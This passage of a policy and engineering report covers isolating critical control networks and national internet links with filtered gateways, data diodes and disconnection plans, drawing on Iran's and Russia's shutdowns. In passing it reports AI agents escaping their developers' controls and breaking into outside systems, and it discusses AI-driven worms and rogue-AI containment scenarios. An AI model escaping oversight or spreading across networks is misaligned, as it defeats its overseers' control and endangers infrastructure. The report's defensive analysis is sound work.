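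Engineers can estimate the pass probability by sending the filter hostile files and counting how many get through. If none do, the test sets only an upper limit on that probability. A filter with pass probability *p* refuses *n* independent test files in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5% once *p* is greater than about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 620 therefore takes about 1,900 refusals and no passes. A gateway that faces ten hostile items a minute needs a pass probability of 1 in 280,000 for a one-day response, and showing that would take about 840,000 refusals and no passes.

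The calculation assumes that the test files are a fair sample of what attackers will send, which they rarely are. Hiring specialists to attack the filter is a more realistic test, but a few weeks of their work can't produce a probability.

The schedules allow a more systematic test. Each schedule has 3,840 characters, all of which must be digits, and 246 of the 256 possible byte values aren't digits. Engineers can take a valid schedule and replace one character at a time with each of those 246 values, which makes 944,640 faulty files. The checker should refuse every one. At a thousand files a second, the test would take about 16 minutes.

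That covers every schedule with a single wrong character. Engineers would add files that are too long, too short or empty, and some with many random faults. They also need valid schedules, because a checker that refused everything would otherwise pass every test. Some of these valid schedules should set a generating unit to exactly its maximum output.

The engineers should do all this on a spare copy of the gateway. They can send the live gateway the EICAR file, a short, harmless file that antivirus companies have agreed to treat as malware. If an alert reaches the person on duty, the scanner is switched on and the alarm works, but the test is no evidence that the scanner would catch anything else.

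### Looking for paths between the networks

In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's CI Fortify initiative issued "Advice for isolating vital systems", written with US and other partner agencies. The advice recommends, among other checks, that monitoring tools regularly try to reach each network from the other and alert staff if they succeed.

The usual tool for testing a connection is ping, which sends a packet and waits for a reply. Ping always fails across a diode because the reply can't come back, so it can't distinguish a one-way link from no link. The operator therefore needs a test computer on each side. One sends numbered packets while the other records what arrives, and then they swap roles. Nothing should arrive in either direction, because the gateway forwards only measurements, schedules and updates in their proper formats. To test the outward diode itself, an engineer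 sends packets from its receiving computer and checks whether any reach the sending one.

A test packet that arrives proves there is a path, but there may still be one if none arrives, since a firewall might block the test packets but not others, or a modem might have been off that day.

Routing tables can reveal paths that the test packets missed. A routing table is a router's list of the networks it can reach and the neighbour to use for each. If every control network address begins with 10.20 and every office address with 10.40, an entry for 10.40 in a control network router needs an explanation. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a well-organised address scheme so that such entries are easy to spot. It also advises owners to check the tables on both sides, either by hand or by having routers report every change to a server that raises an alarm.

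However, a routing table may omit some routes, such as one through a laptop that is plugged into the control network while connected to the office Wi-Fi. An attacker who controls a router can also falsify its table, so someone still has to walk around the site and look at the cables.

### Making the gateway fail on purpose

The only way to be confident that a gateway will fail closed, blocking data when something goes wrong, is to break it deliberately, at a time when staff are ready to manage without it:

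| What the engineers do | What should happen |
| --- | --- |
| Stop the checking program | Schedules and updates stop, while measurements continue |
| Cut the checker's power and restore it | Nothing crosses until the checker has loaded its rules |
| Fill the disk that holds the log | The checker stops passing items, because it can't record them |
| Damage the file that contains the rules | The checker refuses everything and doesn't fall back on default settings |
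| Restart the checker many times in one day | No more than two schedules cross that day |
| Stop the computer that sends measurements | An alarm sounds in the office |

If the checker keeps its count of messages only in memory, each restart resets it to zero. An attacker who found a file that crashes the checker could send two more schedules after every crash, so 50 crashes in a day would raise a cap of two attempts to about 100. The checker should store the count where it will survive a loss of power.

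These tests are also a chance to practise taking schedules by phone, and someone should time how long this takes. But the tests cover only the failures the engineers thought of, and usually only one at a time.

### Outside evaluation

Engineers who test a gateway may share its designers' mistaken assumptions, so an outside evaluation is worth having. The best-known programme is Raise the Bar, run by the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* page, it applies to all cross-domain solutions that protect classified US government information or are sold for export.

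*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024) describes the process at the US Department of Defense. A laboratory first tests every feature of a product, including those the customer doesn't plan to use. If the developer later changes the product or fixes a fault, the laboratory tests the changes. Separate tests cover the filter's rules and the finished installation at its site. After that, the owner has to patch the gateway regularly and renew its accreditation every year.

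The laboratory stage alone can take months, as it did for the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR*. This stage includes penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, according to *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision*, an announcement by the vendor Owl Cyber Defense.

A product that passes has withstood more serious attacks than most vendors use in their own tests. But the NSA makes the detailed requirements available only on government networks, so a private electricity company may be unable to find out what a pass involved. The result also applies only to the version tested, and the NSA updates its requirements every year. Above all, a laboratory test of the product can't detect other routes into the buyer's network, such as a forgotten modem in a switch room.

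The operator would still do better to buy an approved product than to build its own. Adam estimates that developing a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. The operator would still have to write and test its own rules for schedules and updates on the product it buys.

### USB drives

Stuxnet, the worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is the classic example of malware that got around an air gap. The centrifuge facility was not connected to the internet, and the worm probably got in on a USB drive. The Australian Signals Directorate's first *CI Fortify* guide, from 2025, lists Stuxnet as the first malware to target operational technology.

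A recent case in Japan was simpler. In September 2026, Japan's army, the Ground Self-Defense Force, announced the results of an investigation into infected USB storage at a regional headquarters near Osaka. Staff had brought it in against the rules, and the headquarters had registered it as official equipment during the response to the 2024 Noto earthquake. From April 2024, staff used it on systems including some with no internet connection. They skipped the virus scans that the rules required at every use, and nobody detected the malware until February 2025. These details come from 三村 (2026), *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず*.

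The defence ministry describes the malware as an old type that only copied itself, and reports no confirmed spread to other systems and no leak. But according to CyberInsider, a newspaper investigation based on leaked documents found that the incident affected more than 50 computers, some used for classified command and control. Both accounts could be right if "affected" includes computers that staff plugged the storage into without infecting them. Either way, the malware stayed behind an air gap for about ten months, and more harmful malware could have come in the same way.

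After the news broke, Mie prefecture in central Japan checked more than 10,000 USB drives that its staff used for work and found malware on 47 of them, all of it old and inactive (林, 2026, *三重県、庁内のUSBメモリ47個からマルウェア検知 陸自の報道受け1万個超を一斉調査*). If the 50 drives a year that staff bring into the operator's control network were infected at the same rate, an infected one would turn up about every four or five years without anyone targeting the operator.

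SecurityWeek's list of defences includes disabling USB ports on isolated machines, cleaning drives before use and preventing programs from running directly from a drive. The operator can also send the contents of every drive through its import filter, but this will work only if the filter is quick enough for ordinary jobs.

### Suppliers, forgotten links and shared systems

Malware can also arrive inside something the owner trusts. In 2026, the security company Kaspersky found malware in a directory for operating system updates on a computer running a special version of Windows 10 used only by government organisations in Asia. Antoniuk (2026), in *Hackers target government Windows systems in Asia with new malware*, reports that Kaspersky suspects the attackers compromised a supplier or its distribution process. Kaspersky found the malware on only one computer, and nothing indicates that it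 was on an isolated network.

The package also contained genuine programs digitally signed by Microsoft. A filter that accepted a package because some of its files had valid signatures would have let the malware through. The operator's checker should require the supplier's signature on the whole package.

Besides the modems that suppliers build into their equipment, there may be forgotten links, such as an old radio link that still works years after the project that needed it ended. The Australian Signals Directorate tells owners to record every radio, mobile, satellite and Wi-Fi connection. Old phone bills are a good place to look, since someone is usually still paying for the line. A radio survey can find transmitters that aren't on any bill, but it may miss a modem that transmits only once a month.

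AI agents can also find a way out. In 2026, some escaped their developers' controls, including in testing, and broke into outside systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one case.

Shared equipment is harder to spot because it doesn't look like a link between the networks. If the operator backs up its office and control computers to the same server, an attacker who took over that server from the office network could plant malware in the control computers' backups and wait for someone to restore them. The Directorate also warns about shared storage, login systems, clocks, and physical computers that run virtual machines for both networks.

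The equipment used to manage the network needs the same attention. Many organisations use software settings to divide one set of switches into virtual local area networks (VLANs), and anyone who can change those settings can rejoin the networks. The Directorate considers such controls "minimally effective" for separating vital systems and accepts them only as an interim measure. It recommends managing network devices over separate cables, from computers that staff use for nothing else.

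Staff can also open a route on purpose, for money, under threat or to get a job done. The operator can require two people to approve any change to the gateway's rules and keep the logs where the people who make the changes can't edit them. These measures make abuse harder to hide, but two employees working together could still get around them.

### Planning to disconnect

If an attack is under way, the safest gateway may be one that is switched off. The July 2026 advice sets out six steps for an owner who wants to be able to do this:

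1. Identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the essential service.
2. Identify the customers who depend on it most, such as hospitals and military bases, and set a target for how much they need.
3. Group systems by how critical they are and how exposed to attack.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems and mark where to cut it.
5. Build the separation, so that vital systems share no active equipment with other networks.
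6. Write a plan for disconnecting in stages, and test it.

Step 5 usually takes the longest. The electricity operator could unplug its office network in a minute, but if the control computers relied on an office server to check passwords, its engineers might soon be unable to log in to them.

The advice illustrates step 6 with a fictional electricity transmission company that disconnects in five stages. It tells owners to define a trigger for each stage in advance. The operator could adapt the stages like this:

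| Stage in the example | What the operator does | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Stop access by remote workers | Refuses all remote repair sessions | The supplier reports a break-in, or the broker has a serious flaw with no patch |
| 2. Stop remote access from the company's own premises | Unplugs the broker and bans laptops from outside the control network | Staff find malware on any office computer |
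| 3. Cut all links between office systems and the control network | Stops software updates | Staff find malware on a computer that handles imports, or can't explain a burst of refused items within an hour |
| 4. Cut less important links to other control networks | Takes schedules by phone | The dispatcher reports an attack, or an engineer spots a false schedule |
| 5. Isolate the vital systems completely | Closes every inward path and unplugs the measurements too if the diode is in doubt | Staff find malware in the control network, or the government warns of an imminent attack |

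A shift supervisor should be able to act on a trigger at any hour without waiting for a director. The plan also has to be on paper, because an attack may make the computers that store it unusable. The triggers can come in any order, so malware in the control network should lead straight to stage 5.

Stage 4 adds a lot of work because a day's schedule has 960 values. Reading them out at four seconds each would take the dispatcher 64 minutes, or more than two hours if the operator's staff read them back. The dispatcher could shorten the call by giving one setting for several units or by changing settings less often. Staff should type the figures into the same checker that normally receives them, to catch mistakes.

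The Directorate's target is complete isolation, even for owners who get there in stages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) calls physical isolation the most risk-effective solution. This makes sense for a crisis, because any remaining connection is one more thing defenders have to trust.

However, under the advice, owners can use data diodes and cross-domain solutions to keep some data flowing during a long isolation, as the operator plans to do with its measurements. If there is malware in the control network, the dispatcher should treat the readings as possibly false and confirm the important ones by phone. The advice is for owners to get expert help with diodes, because a badly installed one can disrupt the plant by dropping the opening messages between two machines.

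Some organisations can't isolate themselves completely. If the operator's generating units were spread over many sites and linked by a phone company's lines, cutting those lines would break up the control network. In such cases, the Directorate recommends treating the phone company's network as hostile and using dedicated devices to encrypt everything sent over it.

### Three months alone

The Directorate's 2025 guide sets Australian operators the goal of isolating their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. An afternoon's test can't show that an operator is ready for three months of isolation, because some failures develop slowly. A computer clock that drifts by two seconds a day will be less than a second out after an afternoon, but three minutes out after three months. Software licences may expire after 30 days without contact with the vendor, and disks may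 fill with logs that an office server used to collect.

The operator can find some of these problems early by setting the clocks forward on a spare set of machines. It should also disconnect everything at once in at least some tests, as the Directorate recommends, because testing one system at a time can miss dependencies between systems.

Isolation doesn't remove malware already inside, and that malware may be set to act later. The 2025 guide therefore pairs the three-month goal with a second one, the ability to rebuild vital systems completely and quickly. That requires tested offline backups and spare equipment that staff can get to.

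Isolation carries risks, according to the July 2026 advice. Isolated systems miss patches, and people outside can see less of what is happening inside. Staff also depend more on removable media, and the machines that scan those media may stop receiving updates.

The invented figures from the last section show how serious the removable media problem could be. They gave each of the 50 USB drives a year a 1 in 100 chance of bringing in an attack:

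| Arrangement over three months | Chance that malware gets in by a known route |
| --- | --- |
| Gateway open, usual number of drives | 15% |
| Gateway closed, usual number of drives | 12% |
| Gateway closed, twice as many drives | 22% |
| Gateway closed, no drives | Close to zero |

With these figures, isolation barely helps unless the operator also controls the drives, and it does harm if staff start using twice as many drives to replace the closed links. The Japanese army began using its infected storage during an earthquake response, when people were probably in a hurry. An isolation plan should therefore include a stock of new drives, a scanning machine with a way to get updates, and a named person who checks everything that comes in.

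### Isolation against patching

Missing patches matter more than they used to because there are now many more flaws to patch. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) that Microsoft had fixed more flaws that month than in any previous full year. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026), more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded across all software in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of these flaws.

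If Microsoft kept releasing fixes at October's rate, a network isolated for three months would miss about 4,200 of them. Attackers usually exploit 1.4% of flaws, so they would exploit around 60 of these, including some in products that the control network doesn't use. But nobody can tell in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

The best argument for isolating first and patching later is that a flaw does no harm while attackers can't reach it. Malware can also enter through the updates. But if malware does get in, the machines will have months of published, unpatched flaws, of the kind that the worm tested by Guan and colleagues often exploited.

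Whether to pause routine updates depends mostly on the other routes into the network. The operator can pause them for three months at little risk if it has really stopped USB drives and outside laptops. But if staff still carry drives in every week, malware has a fair chance of arriving and would spread quickly through unpatched machines.

In either case, the operator needs a way to bring in the few fixes that can't wait. The two senior engineers who approve urgent fixes could carry them in on a new disc, after phoning the supplier and testing the fixes on a spare machine as usual. They should give priority to the scanning machine and to any computer that reads files from outside, because an attack would reach those first.

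When the operator reconnects, it has thirteen weeks of missed updates to install, totalling 65 gigabytes. Its inward cap leaves only about 2.6 gigabytes a week after new updates, so clearing the backlog through the gateway would take about 25 weeks. Later updates often include earlier ones, which would shorten this, but the operator should still bring the backlog in on checked discs and install it before letting the supplier's engineers back in.

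## Gateways between countries: what they would keep and what they would cost

The electricity operator can isolate its control network by unplugging a few cables. Isolating a country would be harder for a government, because the links belong to many companies, some of them foreign, and millions of people depend on them. But open links do nothing to slow a spreading program, such as the model that reached three other countries in under three hours in Palisade's tests.

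Nobody seems to have published a detailed design for filtered gateways between countries. The closest policy research is about shutting down the internet altogether, and the closest working systems are the restricted networks of Iran and Russia. Those networks provide evidence about costs and leaks, but very little about malware.

### Four policies

A government could leave its international links open, as most do now, or put permanent gateways on them that pass only a few kinds of data. It could also build the same gateways but let traffic bypass them until an emergency. Finally, it could cut the links.

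| Policy | Text messages, payments and weather data from abroad | Cloud services and video calls from abroad | Time to start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open connection | Work | Work | None |
| Permanent gateways | Work, within limits | Mostly fail | Years to build, then always on |
| Emergency gateways | Work, within limits once the gateways are on | Work until the gateways are on, then mostly fail | Years to build, then perhaps hours to switch on |
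| Shutdown | Fail, apart from some satellite links | Fail | Hours if the state controls the network companies, otherwise unclear |

Losing cloud services would disrupt many activities that don't look international. If a hospital keeps its appointment system on servers abroad, its receptionists can't use it once the link closes.

Emergency gateways do not disrupt public use of the network on ordinary days, so they seem like the best compromise. However, malware may cross before anyone switches them on.

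### How little capacity text and payments need

Consider a country of 50 million people. The world's international internet capacity was roughly 1,500 terabits per second in 2024, or about 180 kilobits per second for each person on Earth. At that average, the country would have about 9 terabits per second. These are rough assumptions about what a narrow link would carry:

| Traffic | Assumption | Volume per day | Average rate |
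| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text messages | 20 per person, 1 KB each | 1 TB | 93 Mbit/s |
| Payments | One per person, 4 KB with replies | 0.2 TB | 19 Mbit/s |
| Weather data | Forecasts and satellite readings | 1 TB | 93 Mbit/s |
| Software updates | One copy of each, for a national store | 1 TB | 93 Mbit/s |

Text and payments together need about 111 megabits per second, or one part in 80,000 of the country's capacity. All four flows need about 300 megabits per second. Allowing five times that for busy hours gives 1.5 gigabits per second, or one part in 6,000. Even if these estimates are ten times too low, the link would need only about one part in 600 of current capacity. A 1.5-gigabit link could carry only about 1,000 video calls at once for the whole country.

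Updates use little of the gateway's bandwidth because the national store passes on copies to everyone else. If each of the 50 million people downloaded a gigabyte a week from abroad, together they would need about 660 gigabits per second.

Even a link with very little bandwidth for a country could carry malware quickly. At 1.5 gigabits per second, 100 gigabytes of model weights would cross in nine minutes. A cap on total volume would therefore give a country almost no protection, even against large payloads, which such caps stop best.

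A cap on each sender works better. With a limit of 20 kilobytes a day per person, an attacker would need 100,000 hijacked accounts and 50 days to send 100 gigabytes. Software already inside the country would then have to reassemble the pieces. But sending a 1-megabyte agent would take only 50 accounts and one day.

The number of messages also makes filtering harder. At 20 per person, a billion messages cross each day. If one in a thousand is hostile and the filter passes one in a million of those, about one hostile message gets through every day. Under the island model, an average wait of 30 days requires a pass probability of 1 in 30 million. To show that a filter achieves this, engineers would need it to refuse about 90 million hostile test messages without passing any, which is realistic only for very simple formats.

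### Why a global shutdown is hard

RAND, a US research organisation, has examined the most drastic of the four policies. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks whether the United States could act alone, at short notice, against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. One option is to shut down the global internet, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

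The first uses the border gateway protocol, through which networks announce which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change. An AI might also set up new routes through machines it controlled.

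The government could instead attack the domain name system, which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States. If the root servers stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies of the answers had expired. People would struggle without names, but a program that already had the numerical addresses could still use them.

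The third way is to disconnect the equipment. There are more than 1,500 internet exchange points, where networks swap traffic, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic. The remaining traffic could still travel by satellite or over private links. Disconnecting everything would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement between countries.

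Vermeer warns of massive economic harm from a shutdown, and of disruption to industrial control, finance, public safety and the armed forces, but doesn't estimate the cost. A shutdown would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

The paper makes a strong case that no country could shut down the whole internet on its own and without preparation. Its case that a single country couldn't isolate itself is weaker, because that country would need to control only its own links. Vermeer thinks the United States might be able to cut itself off by forcing its backbone companies to withdraw their routes.

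Vermeer considers physical disconnection infeasible "without significantly restructuring current Internet infrastructure", but building gateways in advance would be that kind of restructuring. The paper leaves out local measures such as dividing networks, so it doesn't assess gateways.

### What officials wanted to unplug

RAND also tested how people might make the decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. About 50 people, a third of them current or former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

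Players in every run wanted to shut down infected systems and isolate vital infrastructure from attack, but they doubted that the government could do it. They had no list of what to disconnect first, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted to know how their emergency measures would affect the economy.

The decision depended heavily on who was behind the attack. If it was China, players favoured a forceful response that would deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues report that players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, yet nobody knew who the attacker was in the first half of the exercise.

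The games suggest that an emergency gateway could sit unused for days while officials argued about who released the program, although four short games can't predict what a real government would do. The gateway's trigger should therefore depend on something engineers can measure, such as the number of infected machines, rather than on identifying the culprit. The players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

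### Iran's closed border

Iran has closed its border to most internet traffic three times since mid-2025. *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), by IODA, an outage-monitoring project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, compares the three closures. In June 2025, during a war with Israel, Iran began restoring allow-listed services in less than 24 hours.

The January 2026 closure, during mass protests, was much cruder. It also took down most of the National Information Network, Iran's domestic internet. People lost access to banking, government and other services, according to Filterwatch's *A Month of Iran's Internet* (2026).

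The third closure began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched air strikes. Iranian networks' responses to IODA's test signals fell to about 3% of their usual level. The domestic network stayed up this time, and Iran later restored Google's text and image search through it. The blackout lasted 88 days, according to DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026).

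During those months, Iran also started selling selected groups wider access under the name Internet Pro. DW's *In Iran, internet access becomes a luxury for the few* (2026) describes its daily limit on foreign websites and international data. So Iran already caps each user's traffic across its border, though for different reasons.

Small payment messages still got through during Iran's internet blackout. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity rose from about 20% of its normal level to more than 75% by the end of the blackout. Internet traffic stayed below 1% of earlier levels for nearly all of the blackout. This recovery fits the estimate that payments need very little capacity, since a Bitcoin transaction is typically a few hundred bytes. The data can't show whether ordinary households could reach their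 money.

IODA's data also contain rare evidence about malware. The project uses a network telescope, which records traffic sent to addresses that nobody uses. Much of this traffic comes from infected machines that probe at random for new victims. The signal from Iran almost vanished in June 2025, and in 2026 it rose slightly as Internet Pro users came online. Apparently, a nearly closed border stops most random probing, and a few privileged connections let some of it out again. The data don't show how well the border would stop a worm that spread through permitted services.

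### Russia's allow-list

Russia's restrictions apply mainly to mobile internet inside the country, so they are a test of allow-lists rather than of gateways at a border. Their official purpose is to hinder Ukrainian drones, which use mobile networks to navigate. By late 2025, there were about 2,000 local shutdowns a month, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

The Russian government listed services that would keep working during internet blackouts. Reuters' *Russia lists local apps that will survive its internet blackouts* (2025) mentions state services, online shops, the Mir payment system and Max, a state-backed messaging app. WhatsApp was not on the list. The plan also kept links between machines open so that cash machines would work, according to Meduza's *Russia prepares ‘white list’ of essential services to keep online* (2025).

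In practice, listed services often failed. Zair-Bek (2026) recalls in *Kremlin Tests Out Its 'Nuclear Option' for the Internet in Russia* that card terminals in shops and cafes stopped working during restrictions in central Moscow in March 2026. Residents told The Moscow Times that the listed services had failed in one area and that even calls and texts had failed in another (*In Moscow, a Week of Mobile Internet Shutdowns*, 2026).

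The problems continued into the summer. Aris (2026), in *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent*, reports that in late July the app or site of Sberbank, the country's largest bank, would not load on any of the four biggest mobile networks. Such failures may happen because a banking app relies on other services, for instance to check security certificates, and stops working if one of them is missing from the whitelist. A government that wants payments to keep working in an emergency has to switch its gateways on beforehand to find out which services fail.

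### How people get round the restrictions

The most common tool is a virtual private network (VPN), which carries a user's traffic inside an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* notes that a VPN can bypass blocks on particular sites but not a complete blackout. During a blackout, people can use foreign SIM cards near a border, pass messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth, or carry files by hand.

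Allow-lists can let through unapproved traffic because many websites share IP addresses. A filter that admits everything at one address also admits any VPN server hosted there. In August 2026, Russia's digital ministry told hosting companies to move allow-listed sites into separate blocks of addresses, partly to counter VPNs, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026).

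Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, has argued that filtering made the country less secure because it drove so many people to VPNs (reported in Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*). This is a serious problem for a gateway meant to stop malware, because people will use VPNs more as the gateway blocks more. Every VPN connection is an encrypted path past the content filter, and people in a hurry to get online may install a VPN that contains malware.

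### What the restrictions cost

After 70 days of Iran's 2026 blackout, the monitoring group NetBlocks put the losses at more than $2.6 billion, or about $37 million a day, according to The Star's *Iran businesses buckle under strain of record Internet shutdown* (2026). A researcher quoted by Fox News (2026) had given almost the same daily figure for the January blackout, but he or she used NetBlocks' calculator, so the two estimates aren't independent. The calculator estimates the immediate loss of output when a country's digital economy goes offline, using data from bodies such as the World Bank.

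Iranian estimates vary more:

- An official at a government ministry put the damage at 5 trillion tomans a day, a tenth of it in the core digital economy. Factnameh, in *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, converts the total to about $38 million at the official exchange rate. At the free-market rate it is about $32 million.
- A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce cited $30–40 million a day in direct losses and $70–80 million in indirect ones, RFE/RL reports.
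- An official of the computing industry's guild gave only $10–15 million for direct, indirect and opportunity losses together, according to Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*.

The International Monetary Fund's April estimate of Iran's annual output was $371 billion, or about $1 billion a day (cited in ASL19, 2026). A loss of $38 million a day is therefore 3.7% of output, and the other totals imply losses of 1% to more than 10%. The later figures are also hard to separate from the effects of the war.

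Partial blocking seems to cost much less. Mitchell's *Iran is Losing More than USD $1M GDP Daily* uses the Internet Society's statistical model to estimate losses from an earlier period of mobile outages and blocked services at $720 million over 600 days, or $1.2 million a day.

The spring 2026 figures are a reasonable starting point for estimating the cost of a very narrow gateway, since Iran's domestic network was working. A gateway that also let foreign messages and payments through would presumably cost less. But Iran had spent years building domestic substitutes for foreign services, so a country that relies on foreign cloud companies could lose much more.

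If gateways reduced output by 3.7% while they were on, an economy that produces $1 trillion a year would lose about $100 million a day. Using them for two weeks a year would cost 0.14% of annual output. Permanent gateways would cost 26 times as much at the same daily rate, though businesses would adapt in time. These figures exclude the cost of building and staffing the gateways, for which there is no good estimate.

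In 2025, Russia tried something close to a rate limit, letting only about the first 16 kilobytes load from many Western websites. The measure is known as the "16 KB Curtain". Top10VPN, which opposes shutdowns, estimates that it cost $3.73 billion, out of $11.9 billion for all of Russia's shutdowns that year, but describes the $3.73 billion as a rough approximation.

This 16-kilobyte cap would be nearly useless as a defence against malware. It would leave room for more than 40 copies of the Slammer worm, and an attacker could send a larger program in pieces over many connections. The cap would also make most websites unusable, because a modern web page is often a few megabytes.

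### How much delay each policy buys

The delay depends on whether a program arrives complete or needs regular contact with the outside:

| Policy | Program that arrives complete | Program that needs an AI model abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open connection | No delay | No delay |
| Permanent gateways | Hours to months, depending on the filter | Slowed greatly, unless it finds a model inside the country |
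| Emergency gateways | Little or none if copies have already crossed | Slowed greatly once the gateways are on |
| Shutdown | Little or none if copies have already crossed | Stopped, apart from links that the government misses |

Emergency gateways and shutdowns come too late to stop a worm as fast as Slammer, because no government will identify an outbreak, agree on a response and switch on the equipment within ten minutes.

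Late action is more useful against AI-driven programs. By the earlier estimate, a worm that relies on a model outside the country exchanges about 24 megabytes with it for each target. That would use up the daily allowance of 1,200 accounts, at 20 kilobytes per account. A worm that found a model inside the country would avoid this limit.

### The case for preparing gateways

The argument for building gateways between countries has five premises:

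1. A program could spread between countries faster than people could contain it.
2. Governments would then want to disconnect.
3. Without preparation, disconnecting would be slow, incomplete and very costly.
4. Prepared gateways would keep essential traffic flowing and delay the program.
5. The delay would be worth more than the harm that the gateways do.

If all five hold, governments should build and test gateways before they need them, even if they leave them open.

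Slammer proved the first premise for simple worms. The premise is plausible for AI-driven worms, but the evidence so far comes from small networks with weak defences. RAND's exercises support the second premise, and Iran's January blackout, which cut off the country's own banks, is good evidence for the third. The main objections concern the last two premises.

#### Copies may already be on both sides

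If an attacker releases a program in several countries at once, gateways between those countries can't keep it out. They can still stop the copies from sharing a better model or sending each other large programs.

This reply only partly works. Better instructions and descriptions of new flaws would fit within one person's daily allowance of text, so copies of a program on both sides of a gateway could keep learning from each other at almost full speed. The objection is strongest against emergency gateways. Permanent ones would already be in place when a program appeared abroad, but they wouldn't help against one that started at home.

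#### Gateways can't filter encrypted traffic

Most internet traffic is encrypted, and apps such as Signal encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. A filter that receives only encrypted data can't check that a message is plain text.

Banks and card companies could check payment messages at the border themselves, since they already decrypt these messages and use fixed formats for them.

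Private messages are harder to filter. The government could ban encryption across the border, but that would expose everyone's messages to it. A better option is to let encrypted messages through, limit their length and daily number, and leave the filtering to an app on the recipient's phone, which would decrypt each message and display it only as text, with no links, pictures or attachments. This would protect an honest user with an uninfected phone, but two infected machines could still exchange encrypted data, and the daily limit would be the only protection against that.

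#### Defenders lose help and patches

During an outbreak, a country especially needs contact with foreign software companies and security researchers. A national store could still receive signed updates, and experts could still write to each other. But many security products constantly query servers abroad, and the products would stop working unless their makers had already put servers in the country.

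Defenders also increasingly rely on AI, and most countries have no frontier model of their own, so their defenders would need to reach models abroad. If 1,000 approved teams each sent 1,000 queries a day, at 80 kilobytes for each query and its answer, the link would carry only 80 gigabytes more a day. But an AI-driven worm needs exactly this kind of channel, so the government would have to watch those teams' computers closely. Countries can meet this objection, but only by preparing in advance, and few are likely to prepare well for an event that may never happen.

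#### The same equipment serves censorship

In *The National Security Internet*, Chander (2026), a law professor at Georgetown University, examines the barriers that governments now put around data for security reasons. Chander argues that these barriers disrupt trade, reduce competition, invite retaliation and give governments more control over speech, while people can easily get round them. Chander's examples concern foreign spying, and a barrier that fails against spies might still slow a worm. The concern about speech applies fully to filtered gateways, because a gateway that blocks everything outside an allow-list lets its owner decide what people may read.

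The purpose of such equipment can change. According to Chander, China's national firewall began as a shield against foreign influence and now also serves to keep data from leaving the country.

Iran and Russia have already used their allow-lists to favour the state. Russia's list includes the channel of the propagandist Vladimir Solovyov, according to Meduza's *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov's channel to white list of sites* (2026). During Iran's blackout, a network of privileged accounts kept posting about the war on X while most Iranians were offline, as ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) documents.

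Emergency measures also tend to stay in place. Russia presented its allow-list as a temporary response to drones, but Aris reports that only 30.5% of mobile sessions in central Russia were unrestricted in July 2026. The ministry publishes neither a single up-to-date list nor clear criteria for getting onto it. In late October, mobile internet in central Moscow was mostly limited to the allow-list for three more days, this time because of two summits (BFM.ru's *В центре Москвы — трехдневные ограничения интернета* (2026)).

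A democracy could build in some protection against misuse. The law could limit the gateways to checking formats, not subjects or senders. It could also require the government to publish the full list of permitted traffic and to reopen the links after 14 days unless parliament voted otherwise. Switching the gateways on could require engineers from several independent bodies to act together. These rules would help as long as the government respected them, but a later government could change the law, and the equipment would already be installed.

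This is the strongest objection to national gateways, especially permanent ones, because the harm to speech is well documented while the delay to malware is mostly theoretical. It applies much less to gateways around particular systems. If power companies, hospitals and AI developers could each isolate their own networks, as Australian operators are asked to do under CI Fortify, the targets where an attack would be most dangerous would be protected without a single switch for the whole country, though everyone else's phones and computers would stay as exposed as they are now.
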